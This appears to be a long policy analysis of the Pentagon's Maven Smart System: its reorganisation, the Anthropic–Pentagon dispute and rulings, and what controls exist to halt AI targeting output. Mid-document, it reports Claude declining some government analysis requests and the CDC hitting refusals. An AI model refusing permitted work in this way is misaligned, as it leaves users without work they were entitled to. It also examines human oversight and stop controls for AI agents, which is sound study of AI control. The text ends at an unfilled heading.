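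In 2022 the Biden administration divided Project Maven. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, took over the imagery work. Its director at the time, Vice Admiral Robert Sharp, said this included the labelled data, the algorithms, and testing and evaluation (Focus Technica, *NGA Will Take Over Pentagon’s Flagship AI Program*). Other parts were to go to the new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), but Demarest (2022) reported in October that this move had stalled because Congress had not passed a full budget (*Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*).

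CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that, under the arrangement that followed, the CDAO paid for the licences and managed the functions that work with text, while NGA produced the computer-vision models. A false "launcher" on an operator's screen was therefore the output of an NGA model, shown on a platform that the CDAO had licensed from Palantir.

The shared name makes Maven and the Maven Smart System easy to confuse. NGA's part, called simply Maven, became a program of record in 2023, meaning a US defence programme with its own budget line and formal management duties. The Maven Smart System, the platform that operators use, did not have that status. In May 2024 the CDAO gave Palantir a five-year contract for the platform worth up to $480 million. Defense Daily's *CDAO Awards Palantir Production Contract For Maven Smart System* put the first order, for more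 licences, at $153 million. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion.

### What Feinberg ordered in March 2026

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg signed a four-page memo that reorganised the management of the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the memo, so public knowledge of it comes mainly from DefenseScoop, which obtained a copy, and Reuters, which reviewed one. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* reports that the memo contains almost two dozen instructions, but press accounts describe only some of them. The rest could include an order about data quality or about halting the system.

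Feinberg wanted the platform to become a program of record by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. He gave officials 30 days to move its oversight from NGA to the CDAO, according to the Reuters report in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). The table compares the assignments reporters have described with the earlier arrangement.

| Function | Before the memo | Feinberg's instruction |
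|---|---|---|
| Running and supporting the platform | NGA and CDAO | CDAO's Maven program office |
| Authorizing official, who accepts the security risk and permits operation | NGA | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering |
| Contracts with Palantir | CDAO's 2024 contract | The Army's existing enterprise agreement with Palantir |
| Computer-vision models | NGA | No change reported |
| Permanent home | Undecided | Possibly a joint command-and-control program office |
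| Approving targets, correcting target records, halting use | Commanders and intelligence agencies, under doctrine | No instruction reported |

Feinberg asked Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, for a plan that would consider a joint office for Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*. CJADC2 is the Pentagon's effort to connect the sensors, weapons and headquarters of all the services. The CDAO would lead Maven until Feinberg approved Michael's plan.

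Most of these assignments go to Michael or to people who report to him. The head of the CDAO has reported to him since August 2025, his directorate takes over the security authorisation, and he proposes the permanent home. Feinberg also let the directorate change the memo's deadlines if a transfer task would disrupt service to the forces. Before March, the CDAO was paying for a system that needed permission to operate from an intelligence agency outside Michael's chain of command. A single chain of command makes it easier to know whom to question when the platform fails, but it also removes an outside office that could have refused permission. Nobody has reported what replaces that check.

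### The September deadline and the November renaming

There appears to be no public confirmation that Maven became a program of record by 30 September. In August, a Pentagon official said only that the department was still evaluating "programmatic options", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). Missing the date would not have breached the memo, because Feinberg had allowed for changes to the timetable. The 2022 transfer stalled, so an order to move a programme does not prove that it moved.

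The Pentagon named Colonel Molly Solsbury, an Army intelligence officer, as program director in the summer of 2026. According to her official biography, CDAO's *Colonel Melissa Solsbury*, she is responsible for working with the services on Maven's expansion and integration. AIAA's *Col. Molly Solsbury*, a profile from an aerospace engineers' association, calls her director of a CJADC2 Enterprise Program Office within the CDAO. The joint office that Feinberg had in mind may therefore already exist in some form, or the profiles may use two titles for one job. Neither profile lists a duty to investigate wrong detections or stale records.

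On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, following an executive order that tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". ExecutiveGov reported that existing programmes and partnerships continued and that the order does not require changes to contracts or regulations. Rules on acquisition and responsible use also remain the same, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Cameron Stanley, who ran the CDAO, still leads the office, which still supports Maven. These accounts do not suggest that the renaming shifted any authority over Maven.

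### What "clear lines of accountability" covers

Feinberg wrote that program-of-record status would "create clear lines of accountability for performance, oversight, and management". The reported instructions partly do this for the software. The program office must answer for platform crashes, the authorizing official accepted the risk of intrusion, and the Army holds the contract that Palantir must fulfil.

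Reporters describe no passage about who has authority over a target, so the commander's authority under doctrine presumably stands. An anonymous former senior defence official speculated to DefenseScoop that program-of-record status might in theory lead the military to do its targeting from the platform, rather than use it to propose targets that humans then review. That status does not authorise software to approve anything, but steady funding and wider integration would make it easier for commanders to drop the review if they later chose to.

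Responsibility for data is harder to determine. CSIS, citing a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that US Central Command's installation of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown. The program office would naturally repair a broken connection between one of those sources and the screen, since that is an integration error. But it relies on whoever wrote or maintains a record to know that a clinic has moved into a building recorded as a depot. It is also unclear whether the office controls the image models. Manson told DefenseScoop that, as she read the memo, nothing would in theory change for NGA's own Maven programme, but that she meant to check.

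If that reading is right, three organisations may need to share information after a single bad nomination: the intelligence agency that holds the record, NGA for the detection and the program office for the display. No reported instruction requires them to do so or specifies which of them must tell the commander.

The authorizing official comes closest to being able to stop the system. An official who permits a system to operate can presumably withdraw that permission, which would end access for every headquarters it covers. However, this power exists to deal with security risks, and it is far too broad a measure for dealing with one doubtful target. It may also be hard to use in wartime. Stanley said in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). If those systems are gone, a headquarters that switches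 Maven off has less to fall back on.

ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* reports that Stanley is also reviewing authorisations in general, which can take up to 18 months, to speed them up. Faster approval would help a program office install a corrected version, but it would also leave less time to find faults in a new one.

DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon and all 11 combatant commands about the transfer. Northern Command expected no disruption and Transportation Command had no concerns. Central Command, which had been using Maven in the war with Iran, referred the questions to the Pentagon, which declined to answer, citing operational security.

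### Accounts, local leads and an eight-hour course

Commands decide much of what happens once they have the software. Under a licence that took effect on 1 October 2026, personnel at any level of Marine Corps commands, including the reserves, can get Maven accounts on the networks they are allowed to use. The previous licence covered only certain commands on one secret network. Terrill reports in Military Times that about 5,500 Marines used the system in the month before an August training summit, and that a Maven application has replaced the service's manual process for situation reports.

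An account gives a Marine access to the system but not the authority to approve a target. Still, wide access affects the quality of the information commanders see. If a company's situation report goes straight into Maven, the clerk who types it becomes a source of data for people outside the company. The Marine Corps encourages each command to appoint an implementation lead, and it planned to publish further guidance separately. The announcement doesn't specify whether the lead must follow up on reported errors or may suspend a faulty application.

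In March 2026 the Army was already fielding Maven while instructors at its Mission Command Center of Excellence were still writing a standard eight-hour, hands-on course for the soldiers who would operate it. Stenson (2026), in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*, quotes the training lead, Mike Clowser, as saying that the Army was fielding the system "so fast" that it needed to deliver training as quickly as possible. The Army also planned to teach Maven to mid-career officers at its staff college and to future commanders.

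Eight hours of training is a short time to learn how a classifier fails in a desert or when to distrust a confidence score, though it may be enough to learn the interface, and the operators may already be trained analysts. The Army's public description stresses practical use and faster decisions, and does not list a lesson on detecting errors or a test that operators must pass. Emelia Probasco, a Georgetown researcher and co-author of *Beyond Targeting*, told DefenseScoop that formal training had lagged because Maven was not yet a program of record, the status that prompts the services to organise training and maintenance. By her account the new status should help, but she also worried that more structure could stifle a system that had grown quickly because it had so little.

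The Army also planned a course for "builders", who make applications without writing much code. According to CSIS, Palantir offers a similar tool for building functions that run on language models. An officer with such tools could build a filter that hides old records or a prompt that summarises target folders, and could introduce an error that came from neither the program office nor the supplier. The public accounts do not identify who tests these local products or who must withdraw a bad one.

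### Palantir's position

Palantir says publicly that its software does not make lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. Louis Mosley, who heads its British business, called Maven "a support tool" and said that military organisations are accountable for its use in combat, TechBriefly reported.

This agrees with US doctrine on approval, but it does not settle who is responsible for a defect in the product. A commander can be fully responsible for ordering a strike while the company remains responsible for a display that omitted an entry from the no-strike list. Whether Palantir owes the government anything in that case depends on warranties, acceptance tests and liability limits in contracts that are mostly not public.

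The available descriptions disagree on who owns the Maven platform. Terrill calls it government-owned software that Palantir developed, but Stanley has called it Palantir's "software-as-a-service product". The Pentagon buys licences for it. The government may own the data and certain models while Palantir owns the underlying platform. Ownership matters for correction because a program office that only licenses the code would normally need the company to change it.

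### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

Much more is public about Anthropic, whose language model Claude has been used inside Maven, because the company sued. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the history. The Pentagon had used a version called Claude Gov since March 2025, through partner companies' platforms. The usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

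Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February 2026 and gave them three days to accept the Pentagon's wording. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Formal supply chain risk designations followed in early March.

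The government's case is about who controls military operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In April, according to MeriTalk, acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote that military authority and operational control belong to the President and the department, "not a tech company". In a memo of 2 March, Under Secretary Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and alleged that the company had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained in a sworn declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two prohibitions.

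Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the government makes military decisions and said that the company had never objected to particular operations. He said that Anthropic had trained and tested Claude and did not believe it could reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address. He told the Pentagon that it was free to choose another supplier and offered to help it switch.

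Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policy, but this does not fully answer Michael's complaint. Under a fixed prohibition, a commander knows in advance what he cannot use the model for. If the supplier can grant exceptions on request, he must wait for its answer, and the supplier holds a power of approval over that use. The record contains Michael's account of the December meeting but no example of a call asking for an exception.

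The prohibition on lethal autonomous warfare would also not have applied to Maven as officials describe it, because a person approves each target. Michael complained in his memo that an Anthropic executive had questioned a use of the model that the existing terms clearly permitted. But before the government took any action against Anthropic, Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. The prohibition would begin to matter for targeting if commanders adopted the arrangement forecast in the April 2026 doctrine, in which AI initiates actions and a person monitors them.

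### What the supplier could reach after delivery

Anthropic stated in sworn evidence in the case that its role on the Pentagon's systems ends once it provides the model to the department or a main contractor. After that, it cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or read the prompts that military users write. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the company cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block an answer. The prohibitions on use were only contractual, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

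The government did not rebut this evidence, and it backed away from its earlier claim that Anthropic had a backdoor. A deployed model also stays the same until it is replaced. To update Claude, Anthropic must train a new model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon then test before the Pentagon approves it for operations.

These facts weaken the concern that a company might switch off a model mid-battle, at least for Claude on these systems. They also mean that errors take longer to correct. If Claude regularly changed "possible launcher" to "launcher" in its summaries of target folders, Anthropic would not see the mistake and could not repair the installed copy. An officer would have to notice and report the error, the company would have to train a better model, and the Pentagon would have to test and install it. Until then, only the government, or a contractor acting for it, could stop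 using the faulty model.

The supplier can influence the model's behaviour before delivery, through training. Claude declined some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence, according to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion article that draws on the appeal record. In a separate case in 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had requests refused because it was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem. Such refusals require no remote access, because the behaviour is already in the model when the military receives it. An operator may discover it only when he asks for something the testers never tried.

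### Why two courts reached different results

Hegseth had used two statutes, and a different court heard the challenge to each. The law before Judge Lin defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August 2026 she ruled that Anthropic did not meet that definition. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it due process. Her reasons included an email of 4 March, sent after the designation, in which Michael told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. She noted, however, that nobody disputed the Pentagon's freedom to choose its AI supplier.

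The US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit considered a procurement law with broader wording. On 25 September it upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had reasonably feared the company might design Claude not to perform functions the department considered authorised and necessary. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the definition of a supply chain risk depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

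The majority and the dissent differed largely over the word "manipulate". The majority took it to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, ordinary product design can count as manipulation, and a supplier that openly trains its model to refuse certain tasks is a risk even if it never touches the model again. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not reach "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her reading seems closer to the ordinary sense of a law about threats to the supply chain, since every AI developer arranges how its product behaves. But the majority identified a real operational problem, because a commander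 who plans around a tool needs to know that it will work.

The case is still open. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). For now the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department.

Together, the two rulings suggest that the government can refuse a supplier's limits and replace the supplier, but cannot punish it for arguing publicly that the limits are needed. Neither ruling decides who must correct a wrong output or who may halt a strike that relied on one.

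### Other suppliers and the terms that matter

OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have also agreed to provide models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy requires an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services, so the three companies' agreements presumably contain one. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns.

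The court record's only information about OpenAI's terms comes from an internal memo that the press later obtained. In it, Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" a "safety layer" to which OpenAI and the Pentagon had allegedly agreed. He was describing a rival's deal on the day his own collapsed, so his judgment is poor evidence of how the layer works. Who runs the layer would matter most for authority. If OpenAI ran it as a filter, the company could block a request during an operation, which Anthropic's written prohibitions could not do. If the Pentagon ran the filter, it could change the settings itself.

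An "any lawful use" clause removes contractual prohibitions but leaves other kinds of supplier influence in place. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) list several, including changes between versions, the threat of withdrawal and the military's reliance on the supplier to explain how a model behaves. They propose that the state control which version runs, be able to return to an earlier one and keep its own logs. Their argument is conceptual, and their worry about unannounced updates did not apply to Claude Gov, because the sworn evidence shows that the Pentagon approved each replacement. Their concern about dependence fits the case better. Michael admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily switch on other models in classified systems.

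The Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days from early March to remove Anthropic's products. There appears to be no public confirmation that Maven met this schedule, or of which model has replaced Claude there. A replacement may make different mistakes on the same documents, so past performance may not be a reliable guide. The change also complicates investigations, because an officer who asks in December why the system summarised a folder wrongly in March may no longer have the same model to test.

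### NATO and Britain

NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025. The system reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026, according to NATO (2026). That milestone concerns whether the system works, not which nation's officer approves a target found with it. When NATO marked the milestone, one of its assistant secretaries general spoke of sharing data under common standards "while respecting national sovereignty". If members keep control over the records they contribute, a NATO headquarters that finds an error may have to ask the contributing country to correct it.

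Britain's Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with Palantir in September 2025 that includes military planning and targeting. Under JSP 936, each major organisation has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, a role absent from the reported parts of Feinberg's memo. If accountability lies with the armed forces, as Mosley holds, that officer would have to deal with a defect in Palantir's product, with whatever help the contract obliges the company to give.

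## What public descriptions say about stopping the system

No directive, memo or contract made public so far names an officer who may halt Maven's output during operations. But the Pentagon and Palantir have shown the software in public, and Palantir publishes documentation for its targeting products. The demonstrations and documentation could reveal what a user can stop, even where no rule assigns the authority to stop it.

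Stopping a decision-support system can mean any of six things:

- rejecting one nomination
- holding all output from a model or a data feed
- calling off a strike after its approval
- switching off a model, or returning to an earlier version
- correcting a record so that the change reaches targets already built on it
- suspending the whole platform

A control for stopping the system helps only if someone has the authority to use it, it takes effect in time, and staff have something to fall back on. A log of its use lets investigators establish who intervened and when.

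The public descriptions cover Maven, Agent Network (a system the Pentagon announced in June 2026) and Palantir's general targeting product. According to unpublished Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed, "MSS [Maven Smart System] is powered by the Palantir Platform", so the public product pages are a fair guide to what Maven could do. They show little about how the Pentagon has set it up, because customers can configure much of the product themselves.

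### Stanley's demonstration of March 2026

Cameron Stanley, then head of the CDAO, demonstrated Maven in a ten-minute talk at AIPCon 9, a Palantir conference. DefenseScoop and CSIS quote parts of the talk. The rest comes from Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, an unofficial transcript that also summarizes what appeared on screen, so the on-screen details below are less certain than Stanley's words.

1. **Map.** Stanley shows a map that combines several data feeds. The user can select and deselect types of data.
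2. **Detection.** A computer-vision model draws boxes around vehicles in drone video.
3. **Nomination.** With a "left click, right click, left click", the user moves a detection into the targeting workflow.
4. **Target board.** The target appears on a board with columns for deliberate targets, dynamic targets, targets in execution and completed ones. Stanley says that each column produces a different type of decision.
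5. **Matching.** The software recommends a unit to carry out the strike. The user can adjust the criteria, which include time to target, fuel and munitions. The top match, STRYKER1, has a time to target of 4 minutes 23 seconds.
6. **Action.** The user picks an option and proceeds to "action" the target. According to CSIS, this is where a user can order the strike.
7. **Assessment.** The screen reports the target as more than 95 per cent destroyed, with no collateral damage.

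Each step a person takes in this sequence brings the target closer to being struck. Stanley shows how to nominate a target in three clicks but not how to withdraw one. In the transcript, he doesn't mention a legal review or the officer who approves the strike.

He also presents nine questions that his office asks before it deploys AI for a decision. They cover the data the decision needs, the expected reduction in human input and the measure of success. None is about who can halt the process or what happens if the data are wrong, although the last, about the plan for later improvements, could lead a team to consider both.

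The omissions are weak evidence about the software. Stanley was giving a short talk about speed at the supplier's own event, so an explanation of cancellation was unlikely. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the video was an "extended Palantir commercial" and did not show the full scope of Maven's functions.

### Why a right to approve is not a power to stop

Admiral Cooper gave his assurance about human decisions in a video on 11 March, during the war with Iran, after US forces had hit more than 5,500 targets there. In the full statement, quoted by DefenseScoop, he said humans also decide "what not to shoot and when to shoot". At a Pentagon briefing on 16 April, he added that "Humans are always in the loop in this process", according to NewKerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026). "When to shoot" goes further than the usual assurance because it covers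 timing as well as the choice of target. But Cooper did not say which human decides, and he did not mention ending an attack already under way in either statement.

Approval and interruption differ most in what happens when people do nothing. If the commander in the depot example never approves the target, no aircraft attacks it. Once he approves it, the strike goes ahead unless someone with the authority to cancel it learns of the problem and reaches the aircrew in time. An analyst who hears about the clinic after the approval may have neither that authority nor a way to contact the crew, and the commander, who has the authority, may not know about the clinic.

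Automatic links to weapons shorten the time anyone has to act. In May, Palantir representatives told the defence publication Janes about a platform that can connect the sensor to the weapon once a human operator has approved the target (Rozouvan, 2026, *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*). In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on from a phone or tablet.

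In another of their examples, a message went over Link 16, a military data link, to an aircraft's fire control computer, and the pilot then only had to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. The pilot could still stop the attack by holding fire, but would do so only with a reason, and a message with a target's location need not include the age of the record behind it. If a force connected an unmanned launcher in the same way, there might be no second person who could hold fire.

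Polly Scully, Palantir's UK defence lead, told Janes that a human stays in the loop and that the system adapts to how far a military "wants to automate targeting", within legal limits. Janes also understood that some European militaries had gone further than others with automatic links. These are a supplier's accounts of its own platform and don't show how US headquarters have configured Maven. Still, they show that an armed force could keep human approval for every target while removing most of the later chances to cancel.

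### AI agents that work between approvals

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in several steps, using other software. It can keep working while a person is still deciding what to do with its last result.

*Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Agent Network uses software agents to scan defence intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders structured options within seconds. The Pentagon says that humans keep authority over targeting decisions and promises rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight. As with Maven's rankings, the assurance about human authority covers only the options that reach the commander. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) notes continuing concerns about the power and governance of software agents.

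Rejecting one option would not necessarily end such a task. Suppose an analyst rejects the depot because he doubts the record. Five minutes later, an agent finds another lorry in the yard and proposes the depot to a different officer. To prevent this, someone would have to stop the task or record the objection in a form that the agent's software uses. Public accounts of the launch do not appear to describe either control or any of the others on the list.

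According to CSIS, Maven also has a tool called Maven Agent Studio, which provides interactive assistants that can access an organisation's information and tools. In a Palantir example from March 2026, an agent received detections from drone sensors and recommended possible next steps. Users can presumably close an assistant they opened themselves.

Some of Palantir's functions may not need a user to start them. Palantir's *Create a Target*, a page of instructions for programmers, contains a sample request in which software creates a draft target. The sample lists the target's origin as an automatic AI detection. This suggests that a customer could let software add entries to the target board without the three clicks in Stanley's demonstration, although a person might still have to move them past the draft stage.

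The NGA also planned to remove people from part of its reporting. According to an article reposted by SoylentNews (2026), its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026. He said that "no human hands" would take part in that particular template or its dissemination. Nobody would approve such a report before it went out, so if it contained a mistake, the agency would have to recall it from everyone who had received it. There appears to be no public confirmation that the agency met the June date, and no public description of how it would recall a report.

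### What the descriptions reveal about the six controls

**Rejecting a nomination** is the best-documented form of interruption. CSIS writes that analysts remain responsible for reviewing and validating the labels that AI models produce, which implies that they can reject a label. In Palantir's general product, a user with "owner" permission for a target can archive it, according to Palantir's *Delete Target*. The company warns that it may change or remove this function. Ownership is a software setting, and the owner of an entry need not be the officer with authority over the strike.

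The product's default stages run from a draft through planning and execution to "closed", which Palantir says means complete. None is for rejected targets, though customers can define their own stages. A headquarters that relied on the defaults might archive the depot, and an analyst who later found the building might not learn why it had been archived.

According to Palantir's brochure *Target Workbench* (2023), the product keeps a history of changes to each target, such as a move between columns. Customers can also set which approvals sensitive targets need. Palantir's *Targeting Area* links map areas to a "target engagement authority", so the software can presumably record who may approve attacks there. A field for the officer who may cancel those attacks would be just as easy to add.

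**Holding a model's output** is a larger task. When Stanley's user deselects a type of data, it presumably disappears only from that user's view. A full hold would have to cover every user and, as with switching Maven off, the targets already on the list. According to Tom's Hardware, Whitworth has said that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. At that rate, a fault that staff noticed after 15 minutes could already have affected 250 recommendations.

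In Palantir's software, a target's entry has fields for the algorithm, the model and its prompts, the agent version and the time of detection. If these fields are filled in, a program office could search for every target that a faulty model had produced since a given time. But the fields are all optional, and the public descriptions do not specify whether Maven's users must complete them.

No public description of the software mentions **calling off an approved strike**. CSIS describes a user who orders a strike and then monitors its effects. US doctrine requires forces to cancel a strike if the target is no longer lawful, so headquarters must have some way to do this, perhaps by radio or through the air operations centre. With a time to target like STRYKER1's, the analyst, the commander and the firing unit would together have less than four and a half minutes to call off the strike.

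**Switching off a model** is probably possible. Palantir (2026) announced in May that a new version of xAI's model Grok was available to customers "with xAI enabled", which implies that a supplier's models can be turned on or off for each installation. That notice concerned the commercial product. According to CSIS, far fewer models are available on Maven's classified networks, so a commander who lost one might have no replacement.

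Stanley said in his talk that his suppliers' tools update over time and that Maven "gets better day after day". Frequent updates make being able to restore an earlier version more important, but he did not mention a way to do this.

**Correcting a record** could work well in principle. Palantir's *Target* describes the product's data model, in which each target must link to one "targetable entity", such as a building, and one building may have several targets. An analyst could therefore correct the building's record once instead of editing each target. Applications can also subscribe to changes and receive them automatically.

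The sample program on the same page requests updates to only two items, the target's number and the desired effect. An application written that way would presumably get no notice if a target listed as a workshop were corrected to a clinic. In another case in the sample, the service reports that it "could not keep track of all changes", and the application must then reload its data. Even a complete update only changes what is on a screen. Someone must notice it and decide whether to hold the strike, and a fire order already sent from the platform may still contain the old information.

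Palantir's brochure also mentions links to no-strike lists and warnings about the "decay time" of intelligence. Such a warning might have saved the clinic, because the depot's entry was two years out of date. But an officer could not tell from the warning whether the old entry was wrong. Buildings rarely change their use, so a headquarters that saw the warning on most of its fixed targets might soon ignore it.

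Suspending the whole platform would affect far more than targeting. A Pentagon official said in September that more than 100,000 personnel now use Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). ExecutiveGov lists logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budget data among its newer uses. An officer who shut down Maven to stop bad target nominations could also cut off the staff who track ammunition. The older systems it replaced are an uncertain fallback, since nobody has explained publicly whether headquarters keep them running or practise working without Maven.

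The table sorts what the descriptions contain. Entries from Palantir concern its general product, which may differ from Maven's configuration.

| Control | Stated | Implied | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject one nomination | Palantir: a user with owner permission can archive a target. Palantir: the product lists changes to a target | CSIS: analysts who validate AI labels can refuse them | How quickly other users see the rejection; whether the log keeps the reason; what staff fall back on |
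| Hold all output from a model or feed | DefenseScoop: a user can deselect types of data | Palantir: optional fields could identify targets from a faulty model | Who may impose a hold on all users; speed; fallback; log |
| Call off an approved strike | Nothing | Rozouvan: a pilot can decline to release the missile | Who may cancel through the platform; speed; fallback; log |
| Switch off a model or return to an earlier version | Nothing | Palantir: customers enable suppliers' models for their own installations | Any return to an earlier version; who decides; speed; fallback; log |
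| Correct a record and update targets built on it | Palantir: applications can receive changes to targets automatically | Palantir: one correction to a building could serve all its targets | Who may correct it; whether approved strikes pause; speed; fallback; log of who received the change |
| Suspend the whole platform | Nothing | DefenseScoop: the memo assigns an authorizing official, who could presumably withdraw permission | Speed; fallback; log; any power for a commander to suspend it locally |

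An entry of "not stated" does not mean that the control is missing. Administrators of large software systems can normally close accounts and disconnect data sources, so Maven very probably has several controls that nobody has publicly described. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who have studied Maven directly, acknowledge in *Beyond Targeting* that classification limits their analysis of the systems in use.

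### Operational security and its critics

The Pentagon says little because of operational security, the protection of information that could help an enemy. Palantir referred DefenseScoop's questions about Maven to the Pentagon. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in April that both also declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war with Iran, when US strikes had settled at between 300 and 500 targets a day. The number of strikes that commanders called off in that period would be useful evidence that the power to stop works, but no figure appears to be public.

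Some of this secrecy may be justified. An enemy who knew which messages cancel a strike could try to forge one. If he knew that headquarters suspend a feed after a certain number of errors, he could plant decoys to cause those errors.

Experts have warned that Pentagon leaders overuse operational security in ways that limit public accountability, according to DefenseScoop. A former senior defence official told the publication that the government was missing a chance to educate the public about responsible use of AI in war. He said that, without facts, people were making assumptions about lethal autonomous weapons. He did not believe that AI was running the war, but he thought viewers of Stanley's video could easily conclude that it was.

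In November 2026 the Pentagon would not confirm who directs the Maven programme (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). An anonymous source told Vincent that Colonel Molly Solsbury, whose appointment had become public in August, no longer held the post. Savan Kong, a former chief experience officer at the Pentagon, said that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail". The renamed Super Intelligence Office now lists only Stanley and his principal deputy on its leadership page.

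The critics make a stronger case for disclosing who holds each office than for disclosing technical detail. The Pentagon published the name of Maven's director during the summer, when US forces were already relying on the system, so it is hard to see why the director's name became dangerous to publish in the autumn. The Pentagon could also state that a commander may suspend a feed, and that the software logs the decision, without revealing the software command used to suspend it. Response times and communication channels are more sensitive, and Congress or an inspector could examine them in secret.

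Official reports add little about stopping the system. The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a related battle management platform, according to CSIS, but budget lines rarely describe individual controls such as a cancel button. A test report could, but there appears to be no public one on Maven's stop controls. The article that SoylentNews reposted also cites the Brennan Center for Justice, a New York policy institute, which found in March 2026 that Hegseth had halved the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office.

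### Proposals for a standard

In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026), two National Defense University researchers writing in a personal capacity, make the most detailed recent proposal. The paper defines meaningful human involvement as the sustained ability to understand, allow, challenge or override a system's outputs. A person may exercise this ability when a decision is made or earlier, through authority over the system's design. The proposed model includes mandatory human checkpoints at set escalation thresholds, transparent outputs and auditable decision logs. Commanders would require deeper human involvement when the risk is high and could allow more autonomy, with safeguards, when time is short.

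One framework divides AI systems into five levels of autonomy and matches each to a form of human engagement. The second level, advisory AI, covers systems that rank options and shape courses of action, as Maven does. At this level, the framework calls for users to question the system's assumptions and logic. Structured intervention points and enforced reviews begin only at the third level, where software carries out limited tasks by itself. Maven probably needs them too, because a commander may have to pause a faulty feed even when every output is only advice. Agent Network is harder to assign to a level, because its agents search continuously but leave the targeting decision to a person.

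Annett and Giordano also argue that AI removes friction that used to force officers to pause and reflect. That is plausible, but some of this friction came from copying target lists between spreadsheets, where corrections could get lost. A deliberate checkpoint could keep the pause without the copying if it gives the reviewer new information or enough time to look for some.

The Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027 would require methods for intervention or termination, and Wei and Shu want the state to be able to restore an earlier version of a model. Neither proposal appears to require that a correction to a record reach the people carrying out strikes already approved on the uncorrected version, or to set a time limit for this. A standard could include both requirements, and officers could test them in an exercise. Staff would plant a wrong record, let a target pass through approval,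 correct the record and time how long the order to stop took to reach the aircrew.

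## What experiments show about people who approve machine recommendations

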